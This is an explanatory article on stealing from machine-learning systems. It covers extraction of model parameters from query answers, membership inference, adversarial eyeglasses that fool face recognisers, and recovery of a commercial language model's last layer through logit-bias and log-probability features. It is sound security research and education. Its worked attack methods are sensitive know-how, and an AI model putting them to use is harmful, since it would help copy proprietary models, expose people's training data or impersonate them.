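# Theft of AI models, training data and recognised identities

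## What can be stolen from an AI system, and what access does a thief need?

A machine-learning system is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers fitted to examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Attackers can steal three things from such a system. They can copy the fitted numbers, called parameters or weights, which together with the model's architecture (the fixed plan of its calculations) determine every output. They can recover examples from the training data, such as a patient's record or a private email address. If the system recognises faces, they can also steal a person's identity by getting the system to accept them as that person.

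Researchers study all of this as adversarial machine learning, which covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of AI systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the closest thing the field has to a standard vocabulary. It gives each class of attack a name and an identifier, and groups the classes by the system property that an attacker violates.

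| What the attacker obtains | NIST's name | Identifier | Property violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about a model's parameters or architecture | Model extraction | NISTAML.031 | Privacy |
| The content of training data, from a predictive model | Reconstruction | NISTAML.032 | Privacy |
| The content of training data, from a generative model | Data extraction | NISTAML.038 | Privacy |
| Knowledge of whether a given example was in the training data | Membership inference | NISTAML.033 | Privacy |
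| A wrong answer, such as another person's name | Evasion | NISTAML.022 | Integrity |

Machine-learning researchers use "privacy" more broadly than people do in ordinary speech, to cover secrets about the model as well as secrets about the people in its data. Computer security specialists would call copying a company's parameters a breach of confidentiality. NIST announced in June 2025 an error on one page of the index where Vassilev and colleagues list most of these identifiers, but the same numbers also appear at the top of the corresponding sections.

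### How training turns data into parameters

The smallest possible model has one parameter. Suppose it multiplies any input by a number *w*, and its training data is a single example with input 2 and correct answer 6. Training starts from an arbitrary value, say *w* = 1, which gives an output of 2. The developer measures the error with a loss function, here the squared difference between the output and the correct answer, so the loss is 16. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* increases. At *w* = 1 it is −16, which means that raising *w* slightly reduces the loss, so training raises *w*. With a step of one tenth of the gradient, *w* goes to 2.6 and the loss falls to 0.64. A second step brings *w* to 2.92 and the loss to about 0.03. After more steps, *w* settles at 3.

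Large models are trained the same way, but with billions of parameters, and the gradient has one entry for each. The one-parameter example shows why stealing parameters and stealing data require different attacks. Anyone allowed to query that model can send it the number 1 and read the parameter from the answer. The training example is harder to recover, because *w* = 3 fits an input of 2 with an answer of 6, 1 with 3, and 10 with 30 equally well. Real models have enough parameters to retain some examples far more closely, and developers call it memorisation when a model can reproduce one.

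Most models that would interest a thief choose among several possible outputs, such as the identity of a person in a photograph or the next word of a text. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each candidate. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

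Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as logits of 2, 1 and 0, because only the differences between logits matter. An attacker who sees the probabilities can therefore calculate those differences, but not the logits themselves. An attacker who sees only the winning answer learns that its logit was the largest, but not by how much.

Gradients can also be used to attack face recognition. An attacker can hold the model's parameters fixed and calculate how the score for a chosen person changes as each pixel of a photograph gets brighter or darker. These calculations show how to alter the photograph to raise or lower that score. An input altered so that the model gives a wrong answer is called an adversarial example. The printed eyeglasses that fool face recognisers are wearable adversarial examples.

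### How a face recogniser decides

The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* lists detection, feature extraction and comparison as the three steps of face recognition. The software first finds a face in the image. A machine-learning model then converts the face into a list of numbers called a template, which the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) also calls a "feature vector" or "embedding". Finally, a comparator computes how similar two templates are. The developer trains the model so that photographs of the same person yield similar templates and photographs of different people yield dissimilar ones.

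Real templates contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a bank has enrolled a customer whose template is (1, 0), and a new image produces the template (0.8, 0.6). A common measure is cosine similarity, which adds the products of the matching entries and divides the total by the lengths of both vectors. Both vectors here have length 1, so the score is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. If the bank has set its threshold at 0.6, the system accepts the new image as the customer's. A stranger with the template (0, 1) scores 0, so the system rejects them.

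This is verification, the comparison of a face with one claimed identity. In identification, the person claims no identity and the system searches a database for them. The textbook chapter *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition* calls the database the gallery and the new image the probe. The system compares the probe with every entry in the gallery and, in the general case, must also decide whether the person is in it.

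Verification and identification can give different answers about the same image. If the bank's gallery also contains a second customer with the template (0.5, 0.87), the image at (0.8, 0.6) scores about 0.92 against her and 0.8 against the first customer. Verification against the first customer still succeeds, but identification returns the second. A stranger at (0, 1) who shifts their template to (0.7, 0.7) to impersonate the first customer scores about 0.71 against him, which is enough to pass verification even though their template is still far from his. The same shift would fail in an identification system because the second customer's template is nearer.

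Lighting, pose and camera noise change the template from one photograph to the next, so a strict threshold locks out some genuine customers (false non-matches) and a lax one lets in some strangers (false matches). NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better for every demographic group, and recommend a false non-match rate below 5%. Police searches often return the nearest candidates however weak the resemblance. In its tests of one-to-many systems, NIST (2019) associated this approach, a threshold of zero, with investigation, and a threshold above zero with identification. For at least 5% of images in those tests, the right person often came first but with a score too weak to tell true matches from false ones, so a human had to decide.

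### What each level of access makes possible

Having the files gives a thief the fullest access. A thief who has a model's weight files and the code to run them can use the model on their own machines, without the owner's usage limits, and can train it further. A thief who has the training set can read the data directly, without reconstructing it from the model. A stolen gallery contains the reference template of every enrolled person. Vassilev and colleagues leave break-ins of this kind to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies.

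White-box attackers know the model's architecture and parameters. They may not have stolen anything, since many developers publish their weights. (NIST defines the term more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data, and calls the many intermediate cases "gray-box".) White-box knowledge mainly adds exact gradients, so the attacker can calculate how every pixel affects the outcome and can test any number of altered images without the owner noticing. Vassilev and colleagues concede that white-box access is a very strong assumption. Researchers make it mainly to test a system against the worst case, so a high success rate in a white-box experiment is by itself weak evidence of the danger to a system whose parameters are secret.

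Black-box attackers see only a model's outputs. They usually have API access, meaning that they can send inputs to a model on someone else's servers and read its responses, as any paying customer can. How much they can steal depends on how much information the API returns.

Full probabilities give an attacker more information than the other usual kinds of answer. With them, the attacker can estimate a gradient without knowing any of the model's parameters, by changing one pixel slightly, querying again, and dividing the change in the score by the change in the pixel. The simplest version takes at least one query per pixel, or 10,000 for a 100 by 100 grey picture. Better methods need far fewer, and Vassilev and colleagues say recent black-box evasion attacks typically need fewer than 1,000.

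Probabilities also make membership inference simple. Training lowers the loss on training examples, so a model tends to be more confident about those than about new ones. A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, and a probability of 0.60 gives a loss of 0.51. In the simplest form of the attack, the attacker sets a cut-off, such as the average loss on training examples, and classifies any record with a lower loss as a member of the training set. This inference is statistical and can be wrong, because a model can also have a low loss on a new record that is easy to predict.

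Some providers return only the top label. Each query then reveals less, at most about 10 bits if there are 1,000 possible labels, but attacks are still possible. An attacker can start from an image that already gets the wanted label and move it in small random steps towards the picture they want to use, discarding each step that loses the label. Membership inference also has label-only versions.

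The most limited form of access is standing in front of a camera. The attacker can choose what to wear and how to stand but cannot edit the image's pixels, and may see only whether a door opens. Any pattern on their face has to keep working as distance, angle and lighting change. Vassilev and colleagues count printed eyeglass frames among the first of these "physically realizable" attacks. They distinguish two aims, which other researchers call dodging (the system fails to recognise the wearer) and impersonation (the system identifies the wearer as a chosen other person).

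NIST tells operators to switch off face authentication after at most 50 consecutive failures, or 100 if the system has adequate checks against masks, photographs and other fakes. A login that followed these rules would block an attack that needed several hundred failures in a row. The attacker would have to practise on a surrogate model that they can inspect, and hope that the result also works on the real one.

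A successful attack at one of these levels can move the attacker to another. Someone with only API access who extracts a model's parameters then has white-box knowledge, and Vassilev and colleagues remark that extraction is often a step towards other attacks rather than the goal. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) describes how an extracted model can help an attacker to recover training data or make adversarial examples. The paper also cites a case in which one attack hindered another, because a hidden backdoor made the model harder to extract. A company that guards its parameters therefore also protects its training data and users, but only partly, since several of the attacks above do not require access to the parameters.

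### In what sense this is theft

Theft ordinarily deprives an owner of something. After any of these attacks, the company still has its weights, the hospital still has its records and the customer still has his face, so calling the attacks theft needs some justification.

When someone copies a model's parameters, the owner loses their secrecy and the investment that secrecy protected. A provider that trains a model on proprietary data and charges per query relies on being the only seller of that model's answers. A competitor with a good copy removes that advantage, even though the original works as well as before. Whether a court would call the copying theft depends on contract, copyright and trade-secret law, and on how the copier gained access.

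Theft of training data often harms someone other than the model's owner. If a hospital's model leaks a patient's record, the patient bears most of the harm, and nobody can make the record secret again. An attacker can sometimes learn private information without obtaining the record itself. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a medical study of people with a rare disease, where knowing that someone's data was in the training set reveals their diagnosis.

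A face is an unusual target for theft because it was never secret. NIST notes in its guidelines that anyone can obtain a facial image by taking a picture. This becomes a problem when systems treat a face as proof of identity. A bank can replace a stolen card but not a customer's face. Some techniques make face templates revocable, so that an operator can retire a compromised template and derive a different one from the same face, but NIST considers their availability limited.

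An attacker wearing printed eyeglasses can make a face recogniser accept them as another person, which gives them whatever access that person has through the system. They take no file or record, leave the enrolled template unaltered, and don't need to know any of its values. NIST's taxonomy therefore places the attack under integrity rather than privacy. It resembles everyday identity theft, in which a fraudster uses a victim's name without depriving them of it.

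This kind of fraud is common, mostly in cruder forms. Several US state workforce agencies used face recognition from a company called ID.me to check claimants. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks, including some that used masks, deepfakes, or photographs or videos of other people. According to federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man succeeded in getting fake driving licences past the service, using various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Vassilev and colleagues don't report that either case involved a calculated pattern like the one on the eyeglasses.

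Such cases also show that a recogniser's headline accuracy is a poor measure of its security. The limit of 1 false match in 10,000 applies to "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own faces and make no attempt to look like the customer. It doesn't measure how often someone who tries would succeed. NIST cites this gap as one reason for requiring that a face be used only alongside a physical authenticator, something the customer possesses.

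## How can a model's parameters be calculated from its answers?

Logistic regression is the easiest model to steal this way because the theft takes only school algebra. Companies use it for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and converts the total *t* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ). With *d* inputs, it has *d* weights and one bias, or *d* + 1 unknown parameters.

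Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that an attacker can undo the last step. If the API returns a probability *p*, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), known as the log-odds, equals the total. Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown parameters, and *d* + 1 queries are enough to find them all if none of the equations follows from the others.

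Suppose the model has two inputs. For (0, 0) it returns 0.8808, with log-odds of 2. Both weights are multiplied by zero, so the bias is 2. For (1, 0) it returns 0.9526, with log-odds of 3, so the first weight is 3 − 2 = 1. For (0, 1) it returns 0.2689, with log-odds of −1, so the second weight is −1 − 2 = −3. After these three queries, the attacker can calculate the model's answer to any input without paying for it.

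The price of this attack depends on the number of queries, not on what the owner spent on data or training. Tramèr and colleagues extracted logistic regressions trained on several public data sets with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. At the time, Google's prediction service charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries, and stealing such a model there would have cost less than ten cents.

They also attacked two commercial services, Amazon Machine Learning and BigML, which trained models on customers' data and used those models to answer queries. The researchers set up the victim models in their own accounts and told the affected companies about the attacks in February 2016. Every copy in this table agreed with its original on all the inputs they tested.

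| Service | Type of model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Adults' incomes | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | Survey of steak preferences | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

The two Amazon attacks cost 7 and 15 cents. Most of the time went on waiting for replies.

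Decision trees needed a different method because they have no equations to solve. A tree sorts each query through a series of questions into one of its endpoints, or leaves, and returns the same label and confidence score for everything in that leaf. The attacker can use the score to identify the leaf, change one input at a time, and note when the score changes. However, the attacker can't distinguish leaves that share a score. The steak tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct scores, and a first version of the attack matched it on only 92% of test cases. BigML also answered queries with some inputs left blank, so a second version could rebuild the tree from the top down and match it completely.

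Tramèr and colleagues also tried neural networks with a single layer of 20 neurons. The equations for such a network can't be solved with a formula, so they searched for parameters that fitted the answers. For a network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries gave a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test cases. But such a search can end with parameters that fit the answers well and are still wrong. Later researchers used the geometry of the network to calculate its parameters directly.

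### Reading weights from the kinks of a ReLU network

Each neuron in a network computes a weighted sum plus a bias, as a logistic regression does, and then applies a fixed function called an activation. Most work on extraction concerns the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. As long as no neuron's total changes sign, the network's output is a linear function of its input. The graph of the output therefore consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, and at each kink some neuron's total is zero.

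Here is a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

- A = ReLU(*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ − 1)
- B = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 4)
- output = 3A + 2B + 5

The attacker knows this layout but none of the nine numbers in it. If they hold *x*₂ at 0 and raise *x*₁ from 0 to 5 in steps of 1, the outputs are 5, 5, 8, 11, 14 and 19. The slope is 0 at first, then 3, then 5, so there are kinks at *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₁ = 4.

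*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) presents a quick way to locate a kink precisely. The attacker measures the slope at both ends of a range and calculates where the two straight lines would meet. For the range from 0 to 3, the lines meet at *x*₁ = 1 with a predicted output of 5, which a query confirms. For the range from 0 to 5, they meet at 2.2, and the predicted output is again 5, but the true output is 8.6. This mismatch shows that the range contains more than one kink, so the attacker splits the range.

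At the kink (1, 0), the slope along *x*₁ changes by 3 and the slope along *x*₂ changes by 6. Neuron B contributes the same slope on both sides, so these changes come only from neuron A. Each change is the size of A's weight for that input multiplied by A's weight in the output, so A's second weight is twice its first in size. Raising both inputs together shows whether the two weights have the same sign. The slope along this diagonal changes by 3, which is the difference between 6 and 3 rather than their sum, so the signs are opposite. A's weights are therefore 1 and −2 times some unknown factor. A's total is zero at (1, 0), so its bias is −1 times the same factor.

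The attacker still has to find out whether that factor is positive or negative, which determines the side of the kink where A is on. After doing the same for B, they can find the input where both totals are zero, (3, 1), and move from there in the two opposite directions that change only A's total. The output is 5 at (3, 1), rises to 14 at (4, 0) and stays at 5 at (2, 2). A neuron that is off adds nothing, so A must be on at (4, 0), and the factor is positive.

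Once the attacker knows the hidden layer, the output is a linear formula in A and B. The attacker can then solve the next layer as if it were the whole model.

An attacker can't learn some facts about the network, however many queries they make. Doubling A's weights and bias and halving its weight in the output, from 3 to 1.5, leaves every answer the same. So does swapping A and B, or adding a neuron that never affects the output. Jagielski and colleagues therefore consider it impossible to copy a ReLU network's parameters exactly. All these versions compute the same function, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one is the original.

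### Accuracy, fidelity and equivalence

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three standards for a copy of a model. Accuracy is how often the copy gives the right answer, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, including the original's mistakes. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly. A copy that labels all 100 correctly has 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity, because it differs from the original on the 10 images the original got wrong. Functional equivalence, the strictest standard, requires the same output as the original for every possible input.

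A thief who wants to offer a rival service needs accuracy, while an attacker preparing adversarial examples needs fidelity, because the copy must share the original's weaknesses. Training a copy on the original's answers can make it accurate, but does not make it equivalent to the original. In one experiment, even copies trained with the same data, starting parameters and order of examples reached only 93.7% fidelity on test images, because of small variations in the graphics processors' arithmetic.

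Calculating the parameters worked much better. Jagielski and colleagues attacked networks with one hidden layer that classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test collection. With about 150,000 queries, they copied a network of 12,500 parameters, and the copy agreed with the original on all 10,000 test digits. With 1.2 million queries on a network of 100,000 parameters, the copy disagreed on two digits. About one slope estimate in 10,000 was badly wrong, and a single wrong weight also makes the neuron's bias wrong, which affects many other inputs. They then corrected the biases and the last layer with a short training run, and reached 99.31% fidelity on a network of 400,000 parameters with 4.8 million queries.

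These figures cover only digits from the test set. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) compared the outputs of copied and original networks on a billion inputs spread over the whole input space. For a network with 100,480 parameters, the earlier method's copy was off by as much as 28, despite the method's near-perfect score on digits. Their method reduced the largest difference to about one part in 100 million, using about 3 million queries and less than an hour.

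No method can guarantee an equivalent copy of every network. Jagielski and colleagues proved that a network can have a distinct response confined to a tiny region of its input space, which an attacker can find only by trying a vast number of inputs. With 8-bit pixels, a network 30 neurons wide can require around 10²⁴ queries. Extraction attacks work because networks trained on real data seldom have responses confined to such tiny regions.

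### From one layer to several

The 2020 paper borrows its approach from cryptanalysis, the study of breaking ciphers. A block cipher scrambles a message in rounds, each combining a secret linear step with a publicly known non-linear one. A ReLU network has the same structure, with its weights in place of the key. Cipher designers spend years making sure that nobody can recover the key by choosing messages and studying the results, but nobody designs neural networks to resist the equivalent attack.

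Each step of the method is harder when the network has more layers. A search for kinks then finds neurons from every layer mixed together. The attacker can sort them because a first-layer neuron's kink runs straight across the whole input space, while a deeper neuron's kink bends wherever it crosses the kink of a neuron in an earlier layer. Two kink points from the same first-layer neuron therefore give the same weights, while points from deeper neurons give weights that do not match.

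Past the first layer, the attacker also can't directly control a neuron's inputs, because they are the outputs of other neurons. The attacker instead has to change the model's input in random directions and solve a system of equations for the weights. At any given point, on average half of the previous layer's neurons are off and the weights attached to them can't be measured, so the attacker must combine partial results from several points.

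Errors also grow with depth. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov found that an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could make the third impossible to recover. To correct this, they used the partial copy to predict where a neuron's kinks should lie, searched nearby for the true ones, and recalculated the weights. This reduced the relative error in a layer from 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵ or better. The largest network with more than one hidden layer that they extracted had 4,020 parameters. The extraction took about 370,000 queries, and the copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than one part in a trillion.

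They could not recover the parameters of much larger networks because of the signs. The test that determined neuron A's sign requires an input that changes one neuron's value without changing the others, and in many deep networks no such input exists. They then had to try every combination of signs, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations, too many for any computer to try.

Shamir, Canales-Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, replaced this search with a majority vote. At a kink, they nudge the input to change the chosen neuron as much as possible, first one way and then the other. The output usually changes more on the side where the neuron is on. A single comparison can be wrong, so they repeat it at 200 kink points for each neuron and take the majority result. They tested this on a network with eight hidden layers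 of 256 neurons and about 1.25 million parameters, trained on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection. Recovering signs took 30 minutes on a computer with 256 cores. In the seventh hidden layer, the method got three of the 256 signs wrong, all where the vote was close.

The attack achieved less than the size of that network suggests, because the new technique found only the signs and relied on the 2020 method for the rest of each neuron's weights. In Schneier on Security's *Model Extraction from Neural Networks*, the security writer Bruce Schneier judged the result "much more theoretical than practical". *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, by Foerster and colleagues, combined both stages into one attack and found the signs so much faster that most of the time was then spent on the other weights. The networks it attacked had no more than 100 hidden neurons.

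### Extraction from the top label alone

All these attacks on neural networks need numerical outputs, from which the attacker can calculate slopes. If an API returns only the top label, the attacker can't calculate slopes but can still find where the label changes. In the logistic regression above, the answer changes between yes and no where 2 + *x*₁ − 3*x*₂ = 0, for instance at (−2, 0) and (0, 2/3). Those two points determine the line, and therefore the ratios between the three parameters, but not their scale, because doubling all three leaves every label the same even though it changes every probability other than 50%.

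Using this kind of search, Tramèr and colleagues needed an average of about 2,050 queries to extract a yes-or-no model from its labels, 50 times as many as they needed with probabilities. For small neural networks, they instead trained a copy, whose answers matched the original's on 99.16% of test cases after an average of 108,200 queries.

In a ReLU network, the line or surface where the label changes also has kinks. Suppose the two-neuron network answers yes when its output is above 8. Near the first kink, the border between yes and no follows the line *x*₁ − 2*x*₂ = 2. At (10/3, 2/3), where neuron B switches on, the border turns and follows 5*x*₁ − 4*x*₂ = 14. An attacker can therefore detect neurons by tracing the border and recording its turns, without seeing any scores.

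Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) used this idea to build a full attack in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*. They report extracting all 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 network with 832 neurons in four hidden layers, using a standard multi-core server with a graphics processor. The best earlier attack using only labels worked on networks of at most four neurons. In their analysis, the number of queries and the computing time grow polynomially, as a fixed power of the network's size, whereas the earlier attack's computing time grew exponentially. They acknowledge that a neuron with no influence on the border cannot be recovered, but consider such a neuron unlikely in a normally trained network.

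In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) raise a serious objection to the 2024 paper's main claim, that the attack is efficient on deep networks. A neuron that is always on has no switching point for the attacker to find, and one such neuron can block the attack on all the layers after it. They argue that the conditions that favour the attack become less realistic as networks get deeper, so it does not always run in polynomial time.

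Ito, Miura and Todo also proposed a partial solution, inferring the missing weights from kinks in the next layer. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) used this method on networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The attack recovered every neuron except those that never or almost never switch on, and the copies agreed with the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. The largest of these networks has 96 hidden neurons, about a ninth as many as the 2024 target.

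*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the slowest step of the 2024 attack, the sorting of border points by neuron, and reports a speedup of several orders of magnitude. It also extends the attack to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. Convolutional networks apply the same few weights to every patch of an image.

### How far this is from a frontier model

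Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any input, and sees the complete output, calculated with 64-bit numbers. They also assumed that the activation function consists of straight pieces, and regarded only this assumption as fundamental.

Several recent papers each relax one of these assumptions. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated attacks on networks whose neurons pass on a fraction of a negative total instead of setting it to zero. This activation still has a kink, but the attacker must also work out the fraction. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) does not require the attacker to know the network's layout, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) removes the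 same requirement for convolutional networks. At the CRYPTO conference in August 2026, Asselineau and colleagues presented work on extracting networks with other non-linear activations.

Deep layers are hard to recover even for attackers with far more access than an API gives. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, let their attack use the victim's gradients, internal values and parameters. In their largest artificial network, it still recovered none of the ReLU neurons in the deepest hidden layer. With Leaky ReLU, which lets a little of each negative total through, it recovered between 51 and 57. This is consistent with the geometry, since a ReLU neuron that is off hides whatever lies behind it. For two CIFAR-10 networks, they completed the copies by training on labels, and the copies agreed with the originals only 56% and 58% of the time.

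Numerical precision limits the attack just as much. In a realistic network the kinks lie close together, so the attacker must measure slopes over very small steps. Near an output of 5, neighbouring numbers are about 10⁻¹⁵ apart in 64-bit arithmetic and about 0.004 apart in 16-bit arithmetic. On a slope of 3, a step of 0.001 changes the output by 0.003, which 16-bit arithmetic can round away. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) concludes that the existing attacks do not apply to its targets, larger convolutional networks running at 16 bits.

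A large language model violates most of these assumptions. Its inputs are words or parts of words, so an attacker cannot change one by a millionth. It usually runs at 16 bits or fewer. Its attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, so its graph has no flat pieces. It is also much larger. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 187,000 times as many as the network in the 2024 attack. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov used about 30 queries per parameter on their 100,480-parameter network. If their method worked on GPT-3, it would take about 5 trillion queries at that rate. Those queries would cost $2.6 billion at Google's minimum price of 2016. Nobody has come close to extracting a whole model of this kind through its API, although researchers have recovered the last layer of some by a different calculation.

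### What rounding and withholding prevent

The obvious defence is to return less information, but rounding the probabilities does little to protect a simple model. In the worked example, rounding the three probabilities to 0.88, 0.95 and 0.27 gives a bias of 1.99 and weights of 0.95 and −2.99, still close to the true 2, 1 and −3. When Tramèr and colleagues rounded the outputs of multi-class logistic regressions to four or five decimal places, their attack worked as well as before. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than one that used only labels. Rounding gave more protection to decision trees that sort inputs into classes, because it makes more leaves share a score. For most of these trees, rounding to three or four places severely weakened the attack.

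Slope-based attacks on neural networks are much more fragile. Jagielski and colleagues say that altering the probabilities, leaving some out or returning only the label each defeats their direct method. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov say that added noise or a label-only API easily breaks theirs. Both papers came before the hard-label attacks, which need only the top label. Rounded probabilities normally still show that label, so rounding cannot protect a model from these attacks. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja also challenge rounding directly in *Output rounding is not a free defense against cryptanalytic neural network extraction*, which *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) cites.

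Withholding probabilities mostly makes extraction more expensive. Extracting the simple models in the 2016 tests took 50 to 100 times as many queries without them, which may be enough to make paying to use a model cheaper than stealing it. Withholding them also hurts honest customers who need to know how confident the model is. A bank, for example, might treat a 51% fraud warning very differently from a 99% one.

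Neither differential privacy nor secure inference guarantees protection against this kind of extraction. Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit what anyone can learn from a model about one person's record. Tramèr and colleagues note that a useless model with every parameter set to zero, whatever its training data, is perfectly private in this sense, yet anyone can extract it. Secure inference uses encryption to let a customer query a model without the customer seeing its parameters or the owner seeing the query. The customer still receives the answer, and Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov point out that their attack needs only answers. Hiding the queries also prevents the owner from checking them for the strange inputs that a search for kinks produces.

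## How much of a commercial language model has been recovered through its public interface?

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two commercial language models and the width of three others in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They used OpenAI's paid API, with the company's permission. Their attack starts at the output and recovers only one layer, whereas the attacks that rebuild small ReLU networks work forwards from the input. It doesn't rely on slopes or kinks, so it also works on models with billions of parameters.

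### Counting a model's width

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a logit for every token that could come next. It does most of its computation on a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden vector, whose length *h* is called the model's width or hidden size. The last layer is a matrix with one row of *h* weights for each token, and multiplying it by the hidden vector gives the logits. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, *h* is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so 4,096 numbers determine all 32,000 logits.

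Here is a model with *h* = 2 and a vocabulary of four words. For the first prompt, the logit of "rain" is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5.

| Word | Weights in the last layer | Prompt 1, hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt 2, hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt 3, hidden vector (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| sun | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| rain | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 10 |

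An attacker sees only the three columns of logits. The third column is twice the first minus the second, and any further prompt would also produce a combination of the first two, because the hidden vector has only two entries. To count the independent columns, the attacker puts them all in one matrix and calculates its singular values, which measure how far the columns spread in each of several perpendicular directions. The singular values here are 14.2, 3.5 and 0. Two are above zero, so *h* is 2.

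In a real model, rounding errors make the singular values that would be zero slightly positive, so the attacker looks for the sharpest drop from one singular value to the next. Carlini and colleagues first tried this on six open models whose width they could check. With Pythia-1.4B, which is 2,048 wide, the number of large singular values rose with each new prompt until it levelled off at 2,048. The count was exact or off by one for five of the six models. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768, because at the model's normal precision its hidden vectors used only 757 directions.

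Low numerical precision can defeat the slope-based attacks, but it made no meaningful difference here. The researchers reduced LLaMA 7B's weights from 16 bits to 8 and then 4, and found the same width with the same number of queries.

### From the width to the weights

The answers also contain the layer in a scrambled form. In the example, the attacker can use the first two columns of logits as a substitute layer, with weights (3, 1) for "cat", (1, 2) for "dog", (4, 3) for "sun" and (5, 0) for "rain". Given the hidden vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1), this layer produces exactly the three answers in the table. Each row of the substitute layer is the corresponding true row multiplied by the same 2-by-2 matrix, whose rows are (3, 1) and (1, 2).

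The attacker cannot determine that matrix, because a model with the substitute layer, and earlier layers that produce the matching hidden vectors, would answer every prompt exactly as the original does. Carlini and colleagues proved that for the common transformer designs (the type of network behind nearly all large language models) nobody can determine the last layer exactly from the outputs. They computed their substitute with the singular value decomposition, which also gives the singular values, because this method is more precise when the attacker has more answers than the minimum needed. For LLaMA 7B, the unknown matrix has 16.8 million entries, compared with 131 million in the last layer.

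To test the result, the researchers used the true weights to find the *h*-by-*h* matrix that best mapped the recovered weights to the true ones, then measured the remaining error. It ranged from 0.00003 to 0.0006 across the six open models, compared with about 0.02 for random weights. An attacker without the true weights could not find this matrix and would still have only the scrambled version, so these errors indicate how much information the attack captures.

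### Rebuilding the logits from a few probabilities

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned every logit. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities, for the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to keep a chatbot from using a certain word. Both features have legitimate uses, but together they made it easy to calculate every logit.

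The difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. A customer can add a large bias to an unlikely token so that it appears among the few the API shows, then subtract the bias from the difference. Suppose the four-word model's API shows only the top two words. For the first prompt, it would show "rain" and "sun" but not "dog". A bias of 10 raises the logit of "dog" from 1 to 11, so its log-probability appears, 6 above that of "rain". Subtracting the 10 leaves −4, the true difference between the logits of "dog" (1) and "rain" (5).

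Repeating this for the other tokens gives every logit relative to one reference token. The most precise version of the method recovered four logits per query, accurate to 23 bits. Carlini and colleagues also showed that an attacker can recover logits without log-probabilities by changing the biases and observing which token the model outputs. The best version of that attack was accurate to 18 bits and took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as the method that uses log-probabilities.

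### Results on OpenAI's models

The researchers attacked five models that OpenAI was serving on 1 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
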